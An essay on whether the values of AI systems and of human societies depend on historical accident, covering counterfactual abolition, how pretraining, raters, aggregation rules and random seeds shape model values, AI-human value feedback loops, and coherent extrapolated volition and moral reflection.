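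The figures are invented, but the real abolitions raise the same difficulty. Clarkson inspired the founder of the main French abolitionist society, and British diplomats and warships pressed Portugal, France and the Netherlands to give up the slave trade. This is an extreme case of Galton's problem, in which dozens of national abolitions may provide little more evidence than one. The later abolitions show how strong Britain's influence was, but not what those countries would have done without it.

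Whether abolition was an accident depends on whether conditions in the late 18th century had made a movement likely, much as some earlier mutation made citrate use possible in one population of bacteria. Brown thinks the politics of the Revolution created those conditions, and Figueroa and Fouka's results suggest that industry helped the movement grow. If industry alone would have been enough to produce a movement, the Revolution may have affected only when and how it arose.

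Brown gives his estimates in words rather than numbers, and they vary. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the 19th century were "very unlikely" given how the world had been in the 18th. In the Asterisk interview, he said he was not calling abolition in the Americas or today's consensus "unlikely or highly contingent", only denying that they were a natural part of modernisation. The two statements may be compatible, because much of what he says concerns dates. He is not convinced that anyone in 1750 should have expected the world to be heading for abolition by 1850, and he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century. Both claims could be true even if slavery had been abolished by 2000 in nearly every rerun of history.

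MacAskill seems more willing to doubt that abolition itself was bound to happen. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if civilisation were redrawn at random, its moral beliefs would probably be worse than ours, and he listed abolition among the gains that could have been lost. But people in most of those other civilisations would probably say the same about their own history, since they would judge the alternatives by the values that history had given them.

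The evidence therefore seems strong that the date of abolition depended on accident, and fairly strong that the route did. The evidence that abolition itself depended on accident is much weaker, because we would have to rule out every other way slavery could have ended over more than two centuries. It would be rash to say either that slavery was bound to end by now or that it would probably still be legal without the Quakers.

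How slavery ended could matter a great deal even if abolition was nearly certain. A society that ended slavery after a revolt, or because owners accepted a good price, might outlaw it without sharing our conviction that it is monstrous. An AI trained on people's moral judgements would learn the conviction, or its absence, rather than the law. Brown also argues that the 19th-century campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the campaign against slavery. He thinks women would have moved towards equality anyway, but the antislavery movement gave them an example and taught them how to campaign. If slavery had ended some other way, today's crowdworkers might still condemn it but disagree about equal pay.

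## Would AI trained again learn the same values?

Other things besides history could have gone differently for an AI like Delphi. The researchers could have hired other crowdworkers or combined their answers by another rule. Even with the same labels, training involves chance, because a computer shuffles the examples and sets some of the model's starting numbers at random.

An AI's values could therefore change if we reran the history that shaped people's opinions, the collection of those opinions, or the training itself. Suppose a company trains its model five times on the same ratings and gets the same verdicts each time. The training is then reliable, but the verdicts might still have been different if the company had recruited its raters in Lagos instead of Ohio. In either place, the verdicts would also depend on the history that shaped people's opinions there.

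### Where values enter a model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web and full of people praising, blaming and arguing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of good answers. In preference training, they use judgments by people or another AI model about which of several answers is better. Written principles such as OpenAI's Model Spec can shape the model by guiding whoever writes the examples or makes the judgments.

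These sources of values are hard to keep apart. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931 so that it would know nothing of the modern world. Its developers taught it to answer questions using examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but they used a modern AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers. After this kind of training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of an internet list. The developers accept that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and they hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future.

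In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced when a model's stances change during post-training. At many points during training, they asked models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances most, often very early. When they trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same starting model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the neutral share rose by only one point, while the supportive share rose by 15.

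Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the new models learned their neutrality from an older model's answers.

Preference training on standard data usually changed the stances much less. The better and worse answers in such data tend to express nearly the same values, so a model can learn little about values by comparing them. However, Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so we can't tell from their results how much of a model's outlook already came from the pretraining text.

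### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can train a model on text from before a certain year, which gives it the opinions of an earlier society instead of ours. They can't do the same for a history that never happened, because there is no text from it to collect.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compared talkie with GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 12 moral questions from old opinion surveys. The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as one about a married woman taking a paying job when her husband can already support the household, and had each model complete it 25 times. The two models' usual answers were on opposite sides for ten of the 12 questions. For example, talkie's completion about marriage between people of different races called it unsuccessful because racial differences prevent harmony.

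Ten out of 12 overstates how much the models' values differ in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions and drew four of them from a pool where American opinion had moved the most. They warn against reading the result as an estimate for moral topics as a whole, which include uncontested matters such as helping a friend, which talkie would surely approve of. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to choose, because it took no position in 94 of 300 early attempts. That reluctance may itself be a value learned in post-training, like the neutrality that other models learned from WildChat.

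It is also unclear how well talkie represents the people of 1930. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and talkie agreed with most respondents on five of them. Random guessing would match the majority on at least five 36% of the time. The polls were all taken after 1930, one of them more than 30 years after, so some of the disagreement may be due to later changes in opinion.

Besides being trained on newer text, GPT-5.5 is far more capable than talkie and went through different post-training. Levine and colleagues have built a better comparison, a "modern twin" that has the same design as talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on recent web text. They compared the two on knowledge, language and arithmetic. Putting Yakura's 12 questions to both would show much more clearly how the training text affects the answers. Talkie's training data also includes some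 later text by mistake, since it can give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the war. That probably makes talkie a little too modern, in which case the real gap is larger.

Talkie's text comes from our own history, so even a perfect model of 1930 would not be a model of a different present. If history were rerun from 1700, it would produce its own 2026, with its own opinions about marriage and punishment. In Beatty's terms, the comparison supports causal dependence, because a model's values depend on the society that wrote its text, but it doesn't show whether that society's values would change in the same way again. Yakura and colleagues discuss building counterfactual scenarios from a common historical starting point, but acknowledge that there would be no historical record to check them against.

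Models trained on old texts from long-separated societies would come closer to a rerun of history. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with an early training cut-off. If it made the same judgments as an English-language model with the same cut-off, recent contact between China and the West could explain little of the agreement.

But what a historical model learns also depends on which texts survived. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) written between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of them come from books in Harvard's libraries, so what the model learned depends partly on which books Harvard's librarians chose to buy. Another 0.07% come from trial records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, which include the speech of servants and pickpockets. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich,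 Loibner and Voth, who built a similar family of models, cites an argument by the researcher Ahmad that such models inherit all the inequalities that decided which documents survived and which were digitised.

Models trained on the same historical text can also express its prejudices differently. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "the Jewish question in Galicia", a small model produced the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one wrote like a demographer and invented contradictory population figures. These are single samples, and the prompt named the topic, so they show only that a user can elicit the prejudice. Given a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice.

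### Different raters

Changing the raters is much easier than changing history. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, imitated the effect with answers from American opinion surveys. They found 200 questions on which the most common answer among Democrats differed from the most common answer among Republicans. They then trained models on reworded versions of some of these questions, with the share of Democratic answers set at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. To measure the result, they used an agreement score:

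agreement = D / (D + R)

Here D is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democrats' answer, and R is the number on which it gives the Republicans' answer.

If the models reflected their training data, training on 60% Democratic answers would produce a score of 0.60. After supervised fine-tuning on that mix, a version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.72. With 40% Democratic answers, it scored 0.26. Switching a fifth of the training answers from one party to the other therefore changed the score by 0.46. On questions with no training examples, the model's answers shifted in the same direction, but less.

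This amplification resembles conformist transmission among children. It remained when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the answers, so it doesn't happen only because a model gives its single most probable answer, which makes a narrow preference look like a firm one. It mostly disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the models' scores then stayed close to the mix in the data.

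The experiment is simpler than a real change of raters. Each "Democratic" answer was the most common one among Democrats, so the data left out the views of Democrats who disagreed. Real raters also judge long answers, and the parties may not differ in how they rate them. Still, the experiment suggests that a modest imbalance among raters could produce a much larger one in the model.

### Different ways of counting

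Suppose the raters are fixed, and three of them rank three possible answers to a moral question:

- Rater 1 prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Rater 2 prefers B to C, and C to A.
- Rater 3 prefers C to A, and A to B.

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are circular, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. If a designer settles the matter by pairwise votes, the result is path-dependent, because it changes with the order of the votes even when no rater's opinion does. If the first vote is A against B, for example, A wins but then loses to C. Whichever answer is left out of the first vote is the final winner.

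Preference training usually avoids votes in sequence. A common method gives each answer a score s, and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

The algorithm then finds the scores that best fit all the raters' choices. This works well if the raters want the same thing and differ only through random mistakes. But raters often differ for reasons that aren't in the algorithm's data, such as their religion or experience with the subject. In that case, the algorithm in effect treats their choices as votes and combines them by a rule that its designers may not have chosen deliberately.

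Suppose five raters compare three answers. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to each alternative, and all five prefer B to C. If the algorithm sees every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. C's total is 0.4. An answer with a higher total always gets a higher score, so the AI learns that B is best. The fitted scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B.

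The algorithm has followed the Borda count, an old voting system in which each voter gives an answer one point for every rival ranked below it. Here A gets six points, B gets seven and C gets two.

This result is defensible, because B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of two raters. The influence of C, which no rater ranks first, is more worrying. If C is removed from the data, A wins, because only the three-to-two vote between A and B is left. Whether the AI prefers A or B can therefore depend on whether somebody happened to include a poor third answer. If the data included which kind of rater made each choice, the algorithm could at least learn both rankings, though someone would still have to decide what to do with them.

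A model trained on people who disagree can end up with very orderly preferences. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to choose between every pair of 144 classroom scenarios, ten times each. Its preferences were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in only 0.22% of sets of three scenarios, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with 23 education experts where they agreed with each other, and differed from them on matters that divided them.

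One of these was emotional support. When 17 of the experts considered two approaches, only one wanted an AI to comfort a stressed pupil directly. Eight wanted it to notice the stress and refer the pupil to a human, and eight thought both approaches were important, depending on the context. GPT-5.1 prioritized emotional responsiveness. We can't tell from this where its preference came from, but a model's consistency doesn't mean that people agree.

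Collecting judgements may also come to involve fewer people. Smart and colleagues found so many papers using language models in place of human raters that they added a question about it to their checklist. An AI judge is cheap to use again, but its judgements will tend to lean the same way each time, so repeating the process would reveal less about how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

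### The same data, trained again

Developers can rerun training, while Gould could only imagine rerunning life. They change only the random seed, a number that controls the chance events in training. Liu and colleagues trained their models on the party questions with three seeds, which altered the order of the examples, some of the numbers the models started with, and the answers the models produced for practice. Across three models and five training procedures, the standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076.

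At the upper end, a model that scores 0.60 on average would typically score somewhere between 0.52 and 0.68. That difference is noticeable, but much smaller than the 0.46 that came from moving a fifth of the training answers between the parties. The model also amplified the majority in the data with all three seeds. In one of the fine-tuning experiments in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a measure of self-interest fell by 30.6 points with one seed and 25.3 with another, so chance affected the size of the change but not its direction.

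These figures may understate the role of chance. An agreement score is an average, so two models can both score 0.60 while giving Democratic answers to different questions. Every run also started from the same pretrained model, so the seeds affected only post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of models' cognitive biases, notes that researchers rarely compare seeds even for fine-tuning, because training large models is expensive. Repeating a leading model's pretraining to see whether its values came out the same would cost far more.

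Choices that look purely technical can matter more than the seed. After supervised fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, which has the model produce several answers and rewards the better ones. They kept the data balanced until the last stage. When DPO came last, 60% Democratic answers in that stage were enough for a score of 0.77. When GRPO came last, after DPO, even 80% gave only 0.74. They suggest that DPO makes a model so sure of its answers that it keeps producing the same one, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. Bhatia and colleagues found that, with the same standard comparisons, one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, while DPO raised it by only one point.

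A model can also carry traces of its earlier training. Liu and colleagues tested how easily an early preference could be removed by giving models with different political leanings a further round of training. Supervised fine-tuning brought any of them back to neutral if the new data were roughly balanced. With DPO, balanced data left the models close to their original leanings, and a strongly Republican model needed a clear majority of Democratic answers to become neutral. Procedures that included GRPO never made some models neutral, whatever the mix of answers.

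Two models may even give similar answers but differ in how easily those answers can be changed, which the current answers alone would not show. Liu and colleagues told neutral models to ignore their earlier instructions and pick the answer of the party they leaned away from. Models that had been neutral since their first stage of training switched 58% of the relevant answers, while those that had started out Republican and later become neutral switched only 7%. Further training had a different effect. In one family of models, it reversed 64% of answers where later stages had changed an early leaning, compared with 26% where those stages had kept it.

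There is serious doubt about whether these experiments measure values at all. The survey options were numbered, and when Liu and colleagues reversed their order, the models' political leanings usually reversed too. So the models had partly learned to pick high or low numbers. Ordinary chat models had a similar weakness, changing about half their choices when the order was reversed. The layout of a question can therefore affect a small model's answers more than retraining does. Autenrieth showed each pair of scenarios in both orders and averaged the results, which partly explains why GPT-5.1 looks so much more consistent.

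### Why models agree with each other

We can compare models that different companies trained instead of retraining one company's model. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral stories that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. These priorities differed systematically between companies, so a model's values depend partly on who trains it. Within each company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average, so more capable models evidently don't just learn that average more accurately.

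The shared leaning towards care and fairness is harder to interpret because the models are not independent. Levine and colleagues point out that all modern models learned from the web, either directly or through other models. This is Galton's problem again. Ten models may agree only because they learned from the same body of text, so their agreement doesn't establish that any company's training leads to much the same values, let alone that capable systems discover something about morality.

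Models can also pick up values from each other in ways that are hard to notice. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of models to lean in opposite directions, then had each model answer 5,000 questions from a reasoning test, a general-knowledge exam or a set of school maths problems. They then trained smaller models on those answers. Although none of the questions called for an opinion, the smaller models came to lean slightly towards the views of the model that had produced the answers. The scores of the two original models in a pair differed by about 63 points on average, and those of the smaller models trained on their answers by between 1.5 and 5.6 points.

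This inherited effect is weak, and a single round of training on ordinary data might outweigh it. But even if a company took great care over its own raters, its model could pick up leanings from another company's model through data that look neutral. Talkie's developers saw something similar when a modern AI judge affected the style of their model, which was trained on text from before 1931. To find out how much the models' agreement depends on the web, we would need models trained on separate bodies of text. Levine and colleagues give this as one reason for training models like talkie.

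### When AI shapes the opinions it learns from

AI can also change the opinions of the people it learns from. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model changed people's views on policy, and short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months.

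Yakura and colleagues found a similar effect on beliefs about the past. They asked 240 people to rate, from one to seven, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. Half then talked to talkie and tried to predict its moral judgements, and their average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66. Among those who did the same with GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Sessions typically took 22 minutes. The researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards, so it may have faded. Talkie also changed people's opinion of their ancestors' values rather than their own values.

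If people's values influence an AI and the AI influences them in return, an early mistake may not correct itself. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of this in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a picture M of its user's values V, and updates it at each step:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

Here λ measures how quickly the assistant learns. The user is meanwhile drawn towards the assistant's picture:

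new V = V + α(M − V)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence. The full model also includes friends' influence, random exploration, and a pull towards whatever values work best in current conditions.

We can see what the feedback does by leaving those other forces out. The user and the assistant then move towards each other until they meet at

(λV₀ + αM₀) / (λ + α)

where V₀ and M₀ are their starting points. Suppose a user's view of some question is 0, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assistant wrongly starts with a picture of 1. If λ is 0.05 and α is 0.2, they meet at 0.8. The user has moved most of the way to the assistant's mistake, and the assistant's picture is now almost perfectly accurate. A test of how well the assistant matches its user would find nothing wrong. If the assistant learns quickly and has little influence (λ = 0.2 and α = 0.05), they meet at 0.2 instead.

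In the full model, experience can undo the mistake. If certain values work best and the user has any tendency to learn them, then the user gets there eventually, but the assistant can cause a long delay. Suppose the best values move steadily by v at each step, and w measures how strongly the user learns from experience. If everyone's situation is the same, the user ends up trailing behind the best values by

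(v / w) · (1 + α/λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, someone with no assistant trails by 0.1, while someone with the slow and influential assistant from the example trails by 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people could become locked into outdated values in this way, and they favour assistants that adapt as values change.

An accident therefore lasts unless something outside the loop corrects it. Tomašev and colleagues assume that each set of conditions has one best set of values. That is plausible for a rule about sharing water in a drought, but less so for the two marriage customs that work equally well everywhere. If experience doesn't favour either custom, nothing moves people away from whichever one their assistants happened to suggest first.

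A related loop can operate without changing anyone's mind, if new models learn from text or ratings that older models produced. In Liu's experiment, a model trained on data with 60% Democratic answers scored 0.72. Suppose each later model learns only from the answers of the one before it. If the amplification follows the earlier formula for conformist children, the strength of conformity f is about 2.3, and the Democratic share rises from 60% to 72%, then 90%, then over 99%. That takes three generations of models, which could come out every few months, while the slightly conformist children took 26 generations to get as far.

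Real developers would not train only on a previous model's answers, and fresh human data at each stage would slow the amplification. Having the models reason before they answer would also slow it, since that removed most of the effect. But the figures still give reason to think that a small lead in the first round of ratings might matter, especially if AI judges replace human raters.

Feedback also makes it harder to find out how much of a model's outlook is accidental. The equivalent of Music Lab's independent group would be raters whose opinions no AI had influenced, and such raters will become harder to find as more people ask AI for advice.

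## Would reflection remove the accidents?

Even raters whom no AI had influenced would hold values that came partly from historical accident. One response is to build AI that aims at idealised values, meaning those people would hold if they knew more and had reflected longer, instead of their present ones. With more knowledge and reflection, people might notice that a conviction rests on a mistake their ancestors happened to make. Reruns of history that began with very different values might then end up with the same ones.

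The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes it as a starting goal for an AI far more capable than people. In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B. The AI's task is to predict the volition of humanity as a whole.

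### Spread, muddle and distance

The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition with an imaginary man, Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

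The phrase "grown up farther together" is included because people form their values partly by influencing each other, so the AI has to predict those interactions too. This brings back the problem from Music Lab, because a predicted conversation among billions of people might go differently depending on who speaks first.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". If chance events will decide whether you want a banana tomorrow, there is spread in your volition about bananas. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance volition, a medium-distance one would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to you.

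The AI should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few people strongly object. This is not a majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. It takes less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards something specific. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop rather than guess. (Yudkowsky was still revising the plan as he wrote. By the end he was unsure whether the rules about agreement belonged in the starting design, because they could make the programmers' first version too hard to replace.)

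This approach handles future accidents better than past ones. Suppose half the world follows one of two equally good marriage customs and half follows the other. Their extrapolated wishes would probably conflict, so the AI would impose neither. But if one custom had spread everywhere by accident, nearly everyone might support it. Like averaging people's ratings, requiring agreement would not remove that accident. The custom would lose its support only if people would turn against it once they knew more.

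Removing a deep accident may also require extrapolating far beyond people's current views. Yudkowsky worries that some ordinary practice of ours will one day look as bad as slavery does now, and he wants the AI to discover this in advance. He also points out that in 1800, even most American abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between Black and white people. An AI that extrapolated their values only as far as they would readily agree would have kept that prejudice. Extrapolating further might have removed it, but by Yudkowsky's rules the AI should then have been more hesitant to act on the result.

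Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. The judge might catch a disaster but might also reject a real improvement, as a judge from 1800 probably would have.

### The case for convergence

The facts about the world are the same for everyone, whatever accidents shaped their opinions. Suppose one person is 90% sure that flogging deters theft, and another only 10% sure. Both then study evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if flogging doesn't deter theft than if it does. The first person's confidence falls to about 0.9% and the second's to about 0.01%, so their different upbringings now make little difference to what they believe about flogging and theft. Forethought accepts that much apparent moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only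 because they expect different consequences.

Other disagreements come from errors that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. AI might be good at pointing them out, and it might be much better at moral reasoning than we are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared even our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If he is right, 2,500 years of disagreement among philosophers about ethics doesn't show that better thinkers would also disagree.

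Yudkowsky adds that hostile wishes tend to cancel out while kind ones add up. In Belfast, Catholics who hated Protestants and Protestants who hated Catholics wanted opposite things, but people on both sides who wished everyone well shared that wish. This seems right, though people who wish everyone well can still disagree about what is good for everyone.

Reflection is more likely to remove the accidents if moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, is correct. Two isolated civilisations would presumably prove many of the same mathematical theorems, and they might likewise discover the same moral truths. Accidents would then affect where they start and how long they take, but not where they end up. But this requires their methods of reflection to lead towards the truth, and a society could also have bad methods by accident.

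### Why reflection might drive people apart

In Forethought's essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that reflection would make people's values converge. They argue that people now agree largely about means. Health, wealth and freedom help with almost any aim, so people who want very different things can all support curing malaria. Most societies may share cooperative values for the same reason.

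With better technology, people could pursue their ultimate aims directly, and those aims could be very different. Suppose one person thinks only pleasure makes a life good, and another thinks what matters is getting what you want. Today they would recommend much the same life. But the first might eventually favour constant, uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second could see that as nearly worthless.

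People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, compares them to two people who set off from the same spot. After ten metres the two must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. If their directions differ by five degrees, they are less than a metre apart after ten metres and almost nine miles apart after 100 miles.

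The comparison works only if nothing pulls the walkers back together. If moral truth or human nature acts like the bowl around Beatty's marble, longer reflection would bring people closer. So our having reflected very little makes present agreement poor evidence that our values would converge, but it isn't evidence that they would diverge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's better argument is that ethics has many free parameters, which are details that general principles leave open. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest possible total happiness, still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has ever had. People who also value other things must decide how much each is worth relative to the others.

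There is also more than one way to reflect. People reflecting on their values have to decide how much weight to give to intuitions about particular cases and how much to simple principles, which arguments to count as persuasive, and how far to depart from the views they started with. If antirealism is true, nothing independent of people's attitudes settles these choices. An antirealist could still say that one way of reflecting is objectively correct, but people usually become antirealists because they doubt that objective standards of that kind exist.

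This is a strong argument against expecting reruns of history to converge on exactly the same values, but a much weaker one against expecting broad agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard because they think a small moral disagreement could deprive the future of most of its potential value. But if people in every rerun came to condemn slavery, reflection would have removed some important accidents, even if people still disagreed about which experiences are best.

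### Would people care about the truth?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but far from certain, because the moral truth might be very strange and people might not want to act on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by their nature. Internalists think they do, so someone who believes that stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to it. If they are right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would push them to act against their own interests, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think someone can believe a moral claim without being moved by it. If they are right, everyone might learn the moral truth and ignore it, as people do when they accept that they should give to charity but don't.

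This is a problem for CEV in particular, because its output depends on what people would want, not on what they would believe. If we all came to believe that we should give up most of our comforts for strangers, but still didn't want to, the AI would leave our comforts alone. Assuming that people "knew more" overcomes their reluctance to learn the truth, but they could still be indifferent to it.

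Many people might also reject the advice of their idealised selves. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, but suspect that after countless years of reflection you could no longer justify putting your partner ahead of strangers. You might well buy the present anyway. It might not help if your idealised self explained its arguments, which Forethought compares to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

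### Which idealised self?

Forethought cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has examined how strange an idealised self might be. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. It can't explain to him why this is good, but it insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. If Carlsmith went through the process that produced this being, he would agree with it. He wonders whether that makes the being right about his values, or whether the process would have replaced them.

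We want to count some ways of changing a person's mind as reflection and others as brainwashing. If there is an independent moral truth, we can ask which ways lead towards it. But Carlsmith examines an antirealist view on which your values are whatever the right process would produce, so there is nothing else to check the process against. He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. Someone who started as an altruist would see the change as corruption before reading the novel and as education afterwards.

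People whose values conflict can know all the facts and still be torn between those values. The order in which they learn the facts might also change which values they end up with. We could instead let each person choose how to reflect, but people are often unsure how to do this and can regret their choice. Asking how their idealised selves would choose is circular, like using the best voting system to count the votes on which voting system is best.

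It also isn't enough that the people who complete a process approve of it, because conflicting processes can each pass that test. Someone who spends ten years in a monastery may conclude that prayer is the best way to discover what matters, while someone who spends ten years in a debating society may conclude that argument is.

Carlsmith accepts that different processes of reflection may lead to many of the same values. For instance, none of his plausible idealised selves wants to eat as many bricks as possible. Where these selves disagree, he thinks we should treat them as advisers and decide for ourselves which to trust. But people raised in a devout society would probably trust different advisers from people raised among debaters, so historical accident could still affect the outcome.

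Yudkowsky recognises this problem. The programmers have to choose a first definition of volition, which the AI then uses to find the definition people would prefer. He says that different first definitions might all lead to the same final one, or might lead to several, each best by its own standard. He can accept several as long as the result is a good place to live. He also remarks that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might affect humanity's future.

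The order of the steps is a similar choice. In a forum discussion titled *CEV*, one critic argues that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder they are to make cohere. The critic would combine the wishes first and extrapolate afterwards. Yudkowsky would let the AI try more than one distance of extrapolation, and two orders of evaluation, to find agreement. He wants to limit the search because an AI that tried enough definitions of what humanity wants could probably find agreement in one of them by luck.

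### Three convictions, three endings

Even one person with one method could end up in different places. Many people share these three convictions, which the philosopher Peter Singer made famous as a puzzle:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to save your expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to buy an expensive suit when the money could have saved a distant child's life.
- There is no important moral difference between the two cases.

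Any two of these convictions are consistent, but all three can't be true. Someone who considers them one at a time, and rejects any that conflicts with those already accepted, will always reject the last one. If the last is the conviction about buying the suit, they conclude that buying luxuries is as bad as letting a child drown. If it is the conviction that there is no difference, they conclude that distance matters. If it is the conviction about the drowning child, they conclude that they may walk past the pond.

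Each of the three positions is consistent, so checking for contradictions afterwards would not make them converge. With ten unrelated puzzles like this one, the same method could lead to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sets of beliefs.

A better method would be to consider all three convictions together and reject the one that seems least certain. Someone whose confidence is nine out of ten about the drowning child, eight about there being no difference and six about the suit would reject the conviction about the suit, whatever order the three came in. But people's confidence also depends on their history. In a society that had always treated other families' children as none of one's business, people might be least sure about the drowning child, and the same method would lead them to conclude that they need not save the child.

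### Does the order of cases change philosophers' minds?

Psychologists have tested something very similar with the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing someone in front of the boxcar. Many people think flipping the switch is acceptable and pushing is wrong, but find it hard to explain the difference.

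People who see Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch more harshly than they otherwise would. Those who see Switch first tend to accept it but still condemn Push, so they treat the cases as different. The order therefore affects which conviction people give up.

Some philosophers have replied that trained experts would not make such mistakes. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that the order in which cases were presented affected professional philosophers about as much as other people.

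Order also seemed to affect the principles that philosophers endorsed. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why pushing is worse than flipping the switch. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. The gap widened to 70% and 28% when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, favoured the same response. Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers chose principles to justify judgements that the order had influenced.

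A larger study supports the result about cases but not the one about the doctrine. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Overall, 24% of those who saw Switch first rated Push and Switch as equally bad or good, compared with 45% of those who saw it second. At least a fifth of people would therefore have answered differently if the order had been different. Philosophers, including those who said they already had a stable opinion, were again about as susceptible as everyone else.

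The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

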